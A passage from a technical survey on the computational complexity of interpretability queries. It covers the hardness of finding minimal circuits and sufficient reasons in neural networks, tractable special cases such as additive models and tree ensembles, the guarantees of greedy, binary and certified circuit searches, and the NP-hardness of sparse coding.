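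One could still hope for an algorithm that returns a slightly larger circuit with a slightly different output. For input features, these two kinds of approximation are closely linked. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats the number of fixed features as a rate and the expected error in the output as a distortion, as in data compression. Finding the smallest set of features for each level of distortion is essentially the same problem as finding the smallest probabilistic reason.

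The proof by Wäldchen and colleagues also covers algorithms that approximate both the size of the set and the probability that it preserves the output. In the example with 10 variables, even if the algorithm may return a set that preserves the output with a probability of only 50% instead of 90%, it cannot guarantee a reasonable size. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) instead relaxes the definition of a probabilistic reason so that subset-minimal ones can be found in polynomial time for decision trees.

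The combined question is open for circuits, and results on other problems don't clearly suggest an answer. Linear programming takes polynomial time when its variables can be fractions but is NP-complete when they must be 0 or 1. By contrast, Adolfi and colleagues note that the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the shortest network connecting a set of points, is NP-hard whether the connections can run in any direction or only along a grid.

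## Restrictions that make the queries tractable

Approximation saves time by giving up an exact answer. Another option is to seek exact answers only for networks or circuits that are small or simple in some respect. Parameterized complexity describes how an algorithm's running time depends on one measure of this size or simplicity, called the parameter, separately from the size of the whole input.

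### When a small number helps

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each perceptron layer. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose only 10 of them, too many for any computer to try. Searching every choice of k neurons from n takes time that grows roughly like nᵏ. An algorithm that took 2ᵏ × n steps would need only about 3 million steps for the same layer and k = 10.

Barceló and colleagues introduce the subject with Vertex Cover and Clique, two NP-complete problems that differ in this way. An algorithm can find a vertex cover of k vertices in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. It picks any uncovered edge, tries both endpoints, since the cover must include one of them, and repeats with the next uncovered edge. It stops after k choices, so it follows at most 2ᵏ paths. Nobody knows a similar algorithm for Clique. Choosing a vertex rules out everything except its neighbours, but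 in a dense graph that may leave most of the vertices.

| Type of problem | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-parameter tractable | f(k) × nᶜ, with the same c for every k | Vertex Cover |
| XP | n to a power that grows with k | Clique |
| NP-hard for a constant k | no polynomial time even for one small k, unless P = NP | colouring a graph with three colours |

Clique is the standard W[1]-hard problem. To prove another problem W[1]-hard, theorists reduce Clique to it and check that its parameter depends only on Clique's. A W[1]-hard problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1].

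### Small circuits in shallow networks

The network that encodes Clique has small dimensions, listed below for a graph with 1,000 vertices, 50,000 edges and a clique of 10 vertices.

| Quantity | Value | Grows with the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 | no |
| Input neurons, output neurons | 1 each | no |
| Largest weight | 1 | no |
| Largest bias, ignoring its sign | 44 | no |
| Neurons in the circuit | 57 | no |
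| Neurons in the network | 51,002 | yes |

The bias and the circuit size depend only on k, and the other values in the first four rows are constant. An algorithm that was fast whenever all these quantities were small would therefore give a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for Clique. Restricting only some of them doesn't help either, because an algorithm that needed only a shallow network, for example, would also work on a shallow network with small weights. Adolfi and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness with all these quantities as parameters together, for both local and global sufficient circuits. Ablation, clamping and necessary circuits are also W[1]-hard for most of the same quantities. Patching is W[2]-hard, one level higher, by a reduction from Dominating Set.

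Their list of small quantities omits hidden-layer width, which grows in this construction. If both the width and the depth are small, the whole network is small.

A limit on fan-in, the number of neurons that feed into each neuron, does help with the local query. Every neuron in a smallest sufficient circuit must have a path to the output neuron within the circuit, because a neuron without one could be removed and the circuit would still work. An algorithm can therefore build all the candidates backwards from the output neuron. If no neuron has a fan-in above 5, there are at most about 250 million candidate circuits of 10 neurons, however large the network is. The Clique network exceeds any such limit because its output neuron receives input from every edge neuron.

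### Testing a short list of components

Every local query is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the total number of neurons, because an algorithm can try every subset of neurons. This approach is impractical for large networks, but it is practical when a researcher has a short list of components to test.

The robustness query, as Adolfi and colleagues state it, includes a list of components, and the question is whether the network's output on a given input stays the same when any k of them are removed. For a list of 20 components, testing every subset takes about a million runs of the network, while testing removals of up to three components takes 1,350. For a list of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, testing removals of up to three heads takes about 498,000 runs, and testing removals of up to ten takes about 8 × 10¹⁴.

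Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking robustness on every input is tractable when the list of components and the number of input features are both small. With 20 components and 20 binary features, brute force takes about a trillion runs of the network. Adolfi and colleagues list as open whether a short list of components is enough by itself. It isn't, unless P = NP, because deciding whether the output stays the same on every input after removing one particular neuron is already coNP-complete.

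Brute force also works for ablation and patching when the list of components is short. For example, Yavuz searched all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The result is exact for the listed components, but a network that still works after every removal on the list may depend on a neuron outside it.

### Depth and the size of an explanation

Depth has a limited effect on explanations by input features. To show that finding the smallest change is harder for 36 layers than for 6, Barceló and colleagues use a series of complexity classes similar to W[1], W[2] and so on. Level t concerns logic circuits of depth t made of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the query is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. Setting t = 1 puts the query for 6 layers in level 10, and setting t = 11 makes the query for 36 layers hard for level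 11. If all the levels differ, the query is strictly harder for the deeper networks. It is still hard for 6 layers, because level 1 is the same class as W[1].

The type of explanation makes a larger difference. To find a change of at most k features that flips a decision, an algorithm can try every set of k or fewer features and run the model once for each. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues note in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) that this puts the query in XP for every model that runs in polynomial time. No similar algorithm exists for finding sufficient reasons in neural networks unless P = NP, because even checking whether the empty set is sufficient is coNP-hard.

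### Rules, trees and ensembles

Ordyniak and colleagues classify explanations for models that people usually consider transparent. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. In the table, coW[1] is W[1] with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

| Model | Query | What stays small | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
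| Rule set | smallest change | number of changes, rule length | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Rule set | smallest sufficient reason | reason size, rule length | coNP-hard even when both are constant |
| Decision tree | smallest sufficient reason | reason size | XP, W[1]-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | check a sufficient reason | number of trees | XP, coW[1]-complete |
| Ensemble of trees | smallest sufficient reason | number of trees, leaves per tree | fixed-parameter tractable |
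| Ensemble of linear models | check a sufficient reason | number of models | coNP-complete for two models |

A rule set is a list of rules with the same outcome, plus a default outcome when no rule applies. Suppose a lender rejects every applicant to whom at least one rule applies. The query is to find the fewest feature changes that would get a rejected applicant accepted, which means that no rule applies any more. An algorithm can pick a rule that applies, try changing a feature to break each of its conditions, and repeat with any rule that still applies. If rules have at most s conditions, a search for k changes follows at most sᵏ paths. With two conditions per rule, this is the same method as for Vertex Cover. Without a limit on rule length, the query is W[2]-hard.

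Sufficient reasons for the same rule set are harder to find. The rules form a formula of terms joined by "or", and deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete, even with three conditions per term. Short, readable if-then rules can therefore still be intractable to explain in this sense. Finding a sufficient reason is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules, so it is feasible when there are few of them.

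Checking a sufficient reason for an ensemble of trees is a clique problem. Each leaf consistent with the features in the reason is a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if the same input can reach both. A clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a possible input, and the reason fails if the leaves in any such clique vote for a different decision. With k trees of m leaves each, there are mᵏ combinations to check. Five trees with 16 leaves each have about a million combinations, but 100 trees with 8 leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Because the number of trees is the exponent, Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

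For linear models, by contrast, checking a sufficient reason is as hard as the subset sum problem even with two models. Suppose an ensemble outputs 1 only if the perceptrons step(3a + 5b + 9c − 12) and step(12 − 3a − 5b − 9c) both do. This happens exactly when 3a + 5b + 9c = 12, so the ensemble can output 1 only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 12. On the all-zeros input the output is 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to 12. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Sigma-2-hard with five linear models. The two-model proof needs weights with many digits. If the weights are small integers, dynamic programming can track all the pairs of sums that the two models can reach.

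#### Models with tree-like wiring

Ordyniak and colleagues also prove a general theorem that, for models written as logic circuits, finding the smallest sufficient reason or the smallest change is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the circuit's rank-width. Rank-width measures how simply the wiring can be split into parts, and it is small when the wiring is close to a tree.

The proof expresses "S is a sufficient reason" as a logical formula of fixed length. The formula is true when the output gate keeps its original value under every assignment of gate values that follows the gates' rules and matches the input on S. An existing general algorithm can find the smallest set that satisfies such a formula. It processes the wiring piece by piece and stores a summary of each piece. The size of each summary depends on the rank-width and the formula but not on the size of the logic circuit.

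This theorem implies the result for small ensembles of small trees, but the bounds are far too large for practical use. For an ensemble with 20 leaves of the relevant kind, the bound on the rank-width alone is about 3 million. The theorem also allows only a constant number of majority gates. One gate can count the votes of an ensemble, but every neuron in a neural network compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so the theorem does not cover large networks.

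### Additive models

Neural networks can also be easy to explain if their features do not interact. A generalised additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results. In a neural additive model, each of these functions is a small neural network:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The model outputs 1 if F(x) ≥ 0. Suppose F(x) = 1 for some input, and changing its four features can lower the score by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. In the worst case, all the features outside a proposed reason cause their largest drops together, so the proposed reason is sufficient exactly when those drops add up to at most 1. The first three drops add up to 0.9, so the fourth feature alone is the smallest sufficient reason. A search that discards the fourth feature first returns the other three, because discarding any of them as well would bring the total above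 1.

Sorting the drops solves the search problem, but computing them can be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on the values the features can take. If each feature has only a few possible values, an algorithm can try them all and find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time. If features are continuous or have many digits, even one component can be intractable, because a neural network can extract the digits of a single number and use them as the variables of a formula. Checking a sufficient reason is then coNP-complete. The problem is easy again for components made of splines, which are smooth curves built by joining simple polynomials, because an algorithm can compute their drops directly.

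*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives an algorithm for the continuous case. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to narrow down each feature's drop until the features can be ordered. A binary search then finds how many features the explanation can leave out. The number of verification queries is at most linear in the length of the network's description. Most queries involve a single-input network, which is much easier to verify than the whole model.

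The table compares this algorithm with a search that discards features in a fixed order and a search that orders them by the output's sensitivity to each.

| Dataset | Features in the explanation: new / fixed order / sensitivity | Seconds: new / fixed order / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 / 16.6 / 16.3 | 36 / 635 / 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 / 12.4 / 3.8 | 133 / 474 / 408 |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 / 15.6 / 9.5 | 318 / 146 / 250 |

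The new algorithm guarantees the smallest explanation and was the fastest on two of the three datasets. Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations for Credit and 25% of those for HELOC were sufficient.

### Where interactions restore the difficulty

Many predictions depend on combinations of features. In an additive model of order k, each component can depend on up to k features. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, for some constant k, finding the smallest sufficient reason for these models is Sigma-2-hard, as it is for neural networks in general.

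Their construction turns each term of a formula into one component. The loan rule "(job and savings) or no debts" becomes job × savings + (1 − debts) − ½, which is positive exactly when at least one term is true. The model's order is the length of the longest term.

The published proof has a gap because it requires every term to have at most a constant number of variables and one term to contain all the variables. The formula then has only a constant number of variables, which makes the problem easy. The theorem is still true, and can be proved by a construction with two features per variable, similar to the one for probabilistic reasons.

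The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables y makes a formula true for every setting of the variables z, which is Sigma-2-complete even for terms of three variables. Each y gets two features, p and q, and every feature is 1 in the input to explain. The score includes a bonus if p and q are both 1 and a large penalty if both are 0. A reason must keep at least one feature of each pair to rule out the penalty, and the size limit allows only one per pair. Keeping p corresponds to making y true, and keeping q to making it false.

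For the formula "(y and z) or (y and not z)", a suitable score is

pz + p(1 − z) + pq − 4(1 − p)(1 − q) − ½.

Fixing p at 1 guarantees a score of at least ½, so {p} is a sufficient reason. If only q is fixed, setting p to 0 lowers the score to −½. If only z is fixed, setting p and q to 0 triggers the penalty. Therefore {p} is the only sufficient reason with one feature, and it corresponds to making y true, which is the correct answer.

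This proof needs components with three features, but the textbook reduction from SAT to MaxSAT with two variables per clause lowers that number to two. The boundary therefore lies between models without interactions, for which a linear number of verification queries is enough, and models with pairwise interactions.

#### Sparse interactions

Refaeli and colleagues recover an efficient method when the interactions are sparse. They group features that interact, merging any groups that overlap. No interaction crosses between groups, so the worst cases of different groups can occur together, as those of single features can in an ordinary additive model. A group of s features has 2ˢ subsets that an explanation could leave free. A verifier bounds the largest drop in the score for each subset, and an integer-programming solver then chooses the combination of subsets that leaves the most features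 free. For a constant s, the number of solver calls is linear in the size of the model.

They tested this on nine datasets with models of order 2, allowing only small changes to the features. On all nine, the explanations were smaller on average than those from either greedy search. On HELOC they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy searches, and took about 12 minutes instead of 50 or more. Higher orders were harder. For a model of bicycle rentals, raising the order from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the largest groups grew from four features to six. The method solved every case at orders 2 and 3, but had much more trouble finishing at order 4.

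For models with denser interactions, they propose a stricter kind of sufficient reason, which allows a free feature to take different values in different components at the same time. Suppose one free feature appears in two components, whose values are −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The real total is 1 either way, but it can fall to −4 if the feature is 0 in the first component and 1 in the second. The stricter requirement therefore rejects some valid reasons. Every reason that meets it is still sufficient, and finding the smallest such reason takes a linear number of solver calls. In tests on the same nine datasets, these explanations were smaller than those from both greedy searches on only four.

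### What is small in real networks

Finding circuits remains hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small, as is often the case in practice. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, and some behaviours depend on a handful of neurons, but the Clique network is even shallower and its circuits are also small. Low-precision weights don't help with finding circuits either, since every weight in the Clique network is 1, but they do help with some queries about inputs. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz recommend rounding the coefficients of additive models, which makes it feasible to compute exact Shapley values for classifiers whose features have few possible values.

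Fan-in is large in standard transformers. Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs, and each input can combine contributions from many earlier components. Training a model to have mostly zero weights could reduce fan-in enough to make a backwards search practical.

The evidence on interactions is more encouraging but limited. In Yavuz's groups of twelve neurons, fewer than 2% of pairs interacted strongly, and 2% of the 66 pairs in a group is about one pair. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, the same rate would give about 94,000 interacting pairs, or 61 partners for each neuron. If these pairs were spread at random, nearly the whole layer would merge into a single group, because groups stay small only when neurons average less than one strong partner. Real interactions may be clustered, which would help keep groups small, but a low percentage in a small sample doesn't show that they are.

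Researchers can also replace a network with a model whose structure makes the queries tractable. Refaeli and colleagues detected the important interactions in a trained network and fitted a sparse additive model to them. Its accuracy was close to the original network's. The guarantees then apply to the additive model and would carry over to the original network only for inputs on which the two models agree. Proving that they agree over a region is again a verification problem.

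Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks may have structure that makes circuit queries easy, but that the available evidence suggests otherwise. This evidence is mainly that searches have returned unfaithful, unnecessarily large or inconsistent circuits. It is indirect, because unrepresentative test data and differences between ablation methods can cause the same failures even when the smallest circuit is easy to find. Measuring fan-in and the number of strong interactions per neuron across whole layers would be a more direct test.

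## Efficient circuit searches and what they guarantee

Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case. Many practical searches instead start with the whole network and discard components for as long as the rest stays faithful. This takes relatively few faithfulness checks and yields a circuit that is "minimal" in some sense, though under the weaker definitions a minimal circuit can be as large as the whole network.

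### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the kinds with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

A circuit's output is the XOR of its components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Two equal components cancel, so the full network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

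| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Single-removal-minimal | Subset-minimal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six | yes | no | no | no |
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | yes | yes | no | no |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | yes | yes | no | no |
| v₂, v₄ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| v₁ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one known component whose removal breaks it. The full network qualifies because removing v₁ breaks it, even though v₆ does nothing. Removing any one component breaks a single-removal-minimal circuit. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, because removing v₂ leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. A subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal because neither component is enough alone, but it is twice the size of the minimum circuit {v₁}.

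Hadad and colleagues present the circuit of v₁ to v₅ as only quasi-minimal, but it is also single-removal-minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The full network, by contrast, is only quasi-minimal. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful, and all 16 are quasi-minimal, which is the weakest minimality label.

### Binary search

Adolfi and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input in polynomial time. It puts the network's n components in some order and tests the effect of removing the first k. The circuit is faithful when k is 0 and unfaithful when k is n, so there must be some k for which removing the first k components preserves faithfulness and removing one more destroys it. Binary search finds such a k by testing the middle of the range and continuing with the half whose ends give different results. The search takes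 about 20 checks for a network with a million neurons.

The size of the circuit that binary search returns depends on the order in which it removes neurons. The network built earlier from a graph with four vertices has ten neurons, and its smallest faithful circuit has eight. If the order begins with the neurons for vertex d and edge cd, the search returns that smallest circuit. If it begins with the input neuron, every test fails because no signal enters the network, and the search returns all ten neurons, with the input neuron as the breaking point. The same can happen in a network of any size.

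Quasi-minimality sets no limit on circuit size. In any network that outputs 1, the whole network meets the definition, with the output neuron as its breaking point, so finding a valid answer requires no search. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that quasi-minimal circuits can contain many superfluous neurons. They suggest ordering the neurons by a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, to steer the search towards smaller circuits. This may work well in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

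### One greedy pass or several

A greedy search tests the components one at a time and discards each one if the circuit still works without it. A single pass over n components takes n checks. Repeating passes until one discards nothing gives a single-removal-minimal circuit after at most about n²/2 checks. For 1,000 components, binary search takes about 10 checks, one greedy pass takes 1,000, and repeated passes take up to 500,500.

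A second pass can shrink the circuit further when some components inhibit the output. In an earlier example, the hidden neurons s, t and v all have activation 1, and the sum at the output neuron is s + t − v − ½. A pass that tests them in that order keeps s and t, because removing either lowers the sum to −½, and then discards v. This raises the sum to 1½, so either s or t can now be removed. A second pass discards s and ends with {t}.

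After the first pass, no single hidden neuron was a breaking point, so the result was not even quasi-minimal among the hidden neurons. Hadad and colleagues prove only that a single pass goes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some stage, not that it ends with one.

In the XOR network, a greedy search discards v₆ and keeps the other five components, whatever the order of the components, and further passes remove nothing more. Binary search can find a smaller circuit because it removes several components at once. With the order v₂, v₃, v₆, v₄, v₅, v₁, it returns {v₁, v₄, v₅}. Greedy search can therefore return a larger circuit than binary search, even though its guarantee is stronger.

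A single-removal-minimal circuit can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest possible circuit. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs the sum of x and any number of pairs of the form relu(x) − relu(x). With 500 pairs, the network has 1,001 hidden components. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a greedy search keeps them all, even though the component that copies x is enough by itself.

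### Monotonicity

These failures occur because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. A faithfulness test is monotone if this never happens. If the test is monotone, a single greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit, as it does for sufficient reasons, because a component that the search could not discard earlier is still needed after the circuit has shrunk.

Zero-ablation is monotone for the network built from a graph, but not in general. In the example with s, t and v, the circuit {t} is faithful but {t, v} is not, because v inhibits the output.

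Trained networks show signs of the same problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes faithfulness on a single input as highly non-monotonic. A small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence, and adding connections can then destroy the match. Faithfulness averaged over many inputs is closer to monotonic. In image classifiers, Anani and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy on its own class rises and then falls as the circuit gains channels.

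#### Certified patching

Hadad and colleagues propose a test that is monotone under certain conditions. It requires the circuit to be faithful on every input in a region, whatever values the removed components take from inputs in that region or a larger one, rather than setting those components to zero. Adding a component to the circuit should then only narrow the possibilities, because a component that could have any value in its range now has only the value it computes.

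This argument requires the components to vary independently. Hadad and colleagues state this as a condition on the network: if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a single input must produce all these values together.

The condition is very restrictive. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so if every neuron counts as a component, the condition can hold only if every neuron in the second layer is constant over the region. The digit classifier in the paper's experiments has two hidden layers, so the theorem does not cover it unless its second layer is constant over the region.

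In the network relu(x) − relu(x) + x, adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The component that copies x is faithful alone, because the two removed ReLU components cancel if both take their values from the same other input. If one ReLU component is added to the circuit, it responds to the actual input while the removed one still takes its value from a different input, so the two may no longer cancel.

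A stricter test avoids the problem by letting each removed component take any value in a range, independently of the others. Each layer's ranges are computed from those of the layer before, and verifiers already compute bounds of this kind. Any value a component computes inside a circuit lies within its range, so adding the component to the circuit introduces no values that the test didn't already allow. The test is therefore monotone at any depth.

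Monotonicity makes the greedy search reliable by changing the query, so some small circuits that used to pass no longer do. In the example, the removed ReLU components could now have the values 1 and 0, which do not cancel. The only faithful circuit is now the whole network, which the greedy search correctly keeps.

#### The open case

For ordinary ablation, Adolfi and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit for one input. Such a circuit always exists, so deciding whether there is one is trivial, and any difficulty must lie in finding it. Greedy search does not answer the question, because it can miss components that can be removed only together, and trying every combination takes exponential time.

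### A lower bound on the smallest circuit

A subset-minimal circuit may still be much larger than the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues measure this gap using the blocking sets described earlier, each of which shares at least one component with every faithful circuit. If the faithfulness test is monotone, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full network leaves an unfaithful circuit, so checking whether a set is blocking takes only one test.

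No faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest selection of components that includes a member of each known blocking set. This lower bound can rise as the search finds more blocking sets. If the selection is itself faithful, it is a minimum circuit.

The number of sets to check grows quickly with their size. The digit classifier has 34 neurons, which form 6,579 sets of up to three neurons and about 1.3 million sets of exactly six. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three and ran the checks on 14 parallel workers, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. Checking sets this way was the slowest of their methods. Binary search was the fastest, but it produced larger circuits than a greedy pass.

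The bound can be wrong if the test is not monotone. In the example with s, t and v, removing either s or t from the full network changes the output. The method therefore records {s} and {t} as blocking sets and gives a lower bound of 2, but {t} is a faithful circuit of size 1.

A circuit found by greedy search can match the lower bound in size without being minimum. In the network relu(x) − relu(x) + x, with patches from a single other input, removing any one of the three components breaks faithfulness. The bound is therefore 3 and greedy search keeps all three components, although one is enough. In the experiments, no circuit was smaller than its bound, as expected under monotonicity, but searches that remove one component at a time would be unlikely to reveal a violation.

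### Tests on small image networks

Hadad and colleagues ran a greedy pass with each of two tests of faithfulness. The ordinary test runs the circuit on three images and checks that its score for the correct class stays within a tolerance of the full network's. The certified test requires a verifier to prove that the score stays within the tolerance for all small changes to the pixels of those images. For the runway network, which estimates a position, the test compares that estimate instead of a class score. Both searches used zero-ablation, so neither guarantees a subset-minimal circuit.

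| Images | Components | Ordinary circuits that proved robust | Average size: ordinary / certified | Seconds: ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

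(Hadad and colleagues give 31 neurons for the digit classifier in one place, but its layers have 13, 11 and 10.)

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method requires. They were on average only 2% to 26% larger than the circuits from the ordinary search, but they took far longer to find. The comparison is limited evidence about sampling in general, because the ordinary search used only three images. A search that also tested many slightly altered copies of each image might avoid some of the failures with far less computation than verification needs.

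The results also depend on how much the circuit has to guarantee. In the table, each pixel in the digit images could change by up to 0.01. With a limit of 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the certified ones kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. Under a looser output requirement, where the circuit only had to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, ordinary circuits averaged 5 neurons and 73% of them were robust, while certified circuits averaged 12 neurons.

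A separate experiment kept the images fixed and replaced the removed components' values with values from nearby inputs. The certified circuits for digits had 17 neurons, compared with 20 under zero-ablation. But values from nearby inputs still contain much of the information about the original image. If the region of nearby inputs shrank to a single point, every removed neuron would keep its normal value, and a circuit with no components would pass. In one run that varied both the inputs and the patched values, the search discarded every component. A circuit may therefore be small under this test only because the patched values contain the information needed for the answer.

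All these networks are tiny by current standards. The digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, and certifying one circuit in it took about ten minutes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that circuit discovery based on verification still works only on small models.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a way to avoid part of this difficulty. After attempts to verify circuits found in trained transformers failed, the researchers installed a symbolic program as a circuit's attention mechanism. A solver can then check whether the circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated set. This guarantee covers the circuit they built, which may work differently from the one training produced.

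### Stability when the dataset changes

Verification can show that a given circuit matches the network on a region of inputs, but a search with slightly different examples might have returned another circuit. Certified Circuits, a resampling method by Anani and colleagues, addresses this sensitivity to the examples. It deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs an existing search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if a statistical test shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the search selects it in more than a share τ of runs. It leaves out components without a clear majority either way.

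Changing an example can affect a run only if the run doesn't delete that example. If r examples change, a run deletes all of them with probability pʳ, so the changes can shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component with a share above τ therefore keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. One change leaves a share of at least 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, but two could leave only 0.31, so the guarantee covers one change in a set of 50 images.

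A component can keep its majority and still drop out of the circuit, for example if one change lowers its share of the vote from 96% to 56%, when the threshold for inclusion is 95%. Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same, although they describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged.

Higher deletion rates extend the guarantee to more changes. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years, p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9 give a guarantee for 50 changes. But the dataset had 100 prompts, so a run would keep only one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none. A component could therefore reach 90% of the votes only if the search also selected it in many of the runs without any data.

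The method needs no verifier, so it works on much larger networks than certified patching does. If the search scores each example separately, it can save and reuse the scores. For ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, one run took 1.0 second and 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds in total. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small used 13% of the model's 32,491 connections, and the ordinary circuit used 30%. Both answered every test prompt correctly.

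Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since a search that returned the same arbitrary components for every dataset would be perfectly stable. The accuracy figures for image circuits do not show faithfulness either. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen to fool classifiers, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A faithful circuit would have reproduced most of the network's mistakes. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so one that labelled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

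## Sparse coding, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

A circuit search needs a list of candidate components. Single neurons can be awkward components, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, and working out which features are present in an activation becomes a search problem.

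An activation y is a list of m numbers. A dictionary is a list of n unit vectors, usually with n much larger than m, which form the columns of a matrix D. Sparse coding is the problem of writing y as a sum of at most k dictionary vectors, each multiplied by some number. This means finding a code x with at most k nonzero entries such that Dx = y. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding both the dictionary and the codes from a collection of activations alone.

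A sparse autoencoder also learns a dictionary D, but it computes each code with one fast calculation instead of a search. Its encoder computes the code z = σ(W(y − b)), where σ sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Its decoder computes Dz + b, and training adjusts D, W and b to bring this output close to y.

An autoencoder can miss the features a model uses because the best dictionary and codes are too hard to compute, because the encoder is too simple to produce the best codes, or because the best codes don't correspond to the model's features. Hardness results apply only to the first of these reasons.

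### Why sparse coding is hard

*Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) proved that sparse coding is NP-hard by a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda gave a similar proof in 1997. Exact Cover by 3-Sets is the problem of deciding, given 3k elements and a collection of three-element sets, whether some k of the sets together contain every element exactly once. With the elements 1 to 6 and the sets {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the answer is yes, because {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} together contain each element once.

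The reduction turns each set into a vector with a 1 for every element in the set and a 0 for every other element:

- {1,2,3} becomes (1,1,1,0,0,0).
- {3,4,5} becomes (0,0,1,1,1,0).
- {4,5,6} becomes (0,0,0,1,1,1).

The activation to explain is (1,1,1,1,1,1), with k = 2. The first and last vectors add up to it. (Dividing the vectors by √3 gives them length 1 and only rescales the code.)

Conversely, suppose some combination of at most k vectors gives the all-ones activation. Every element must belong to at least one of their sets, since otherwise the sum would be 0 in that position. k sets of three elements can cover 3k elements only if no two overlap, so the sets form an exact cover. The proof also works if the sum may be slightly off, because a missing element causes an error of 1 in its position.

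A common greedy method, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly adds the vector that overlaps most with the unexplained part of the activation and then refits all the coefficients. In the example, the three vectors tie at the start. If the method picks {3,4,5} first, it adds {1,2,3} next, which reaches the limit of two vectors and leaves element 6 uncovered.

Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, uses the same kind of construction to show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a code whose size is within a factor slightly below ln m of the smallest. Small instances are still manageable. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, searched for exact solutions with branch-and-cut, a standard integer programming technique.

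### Learning the dictionary

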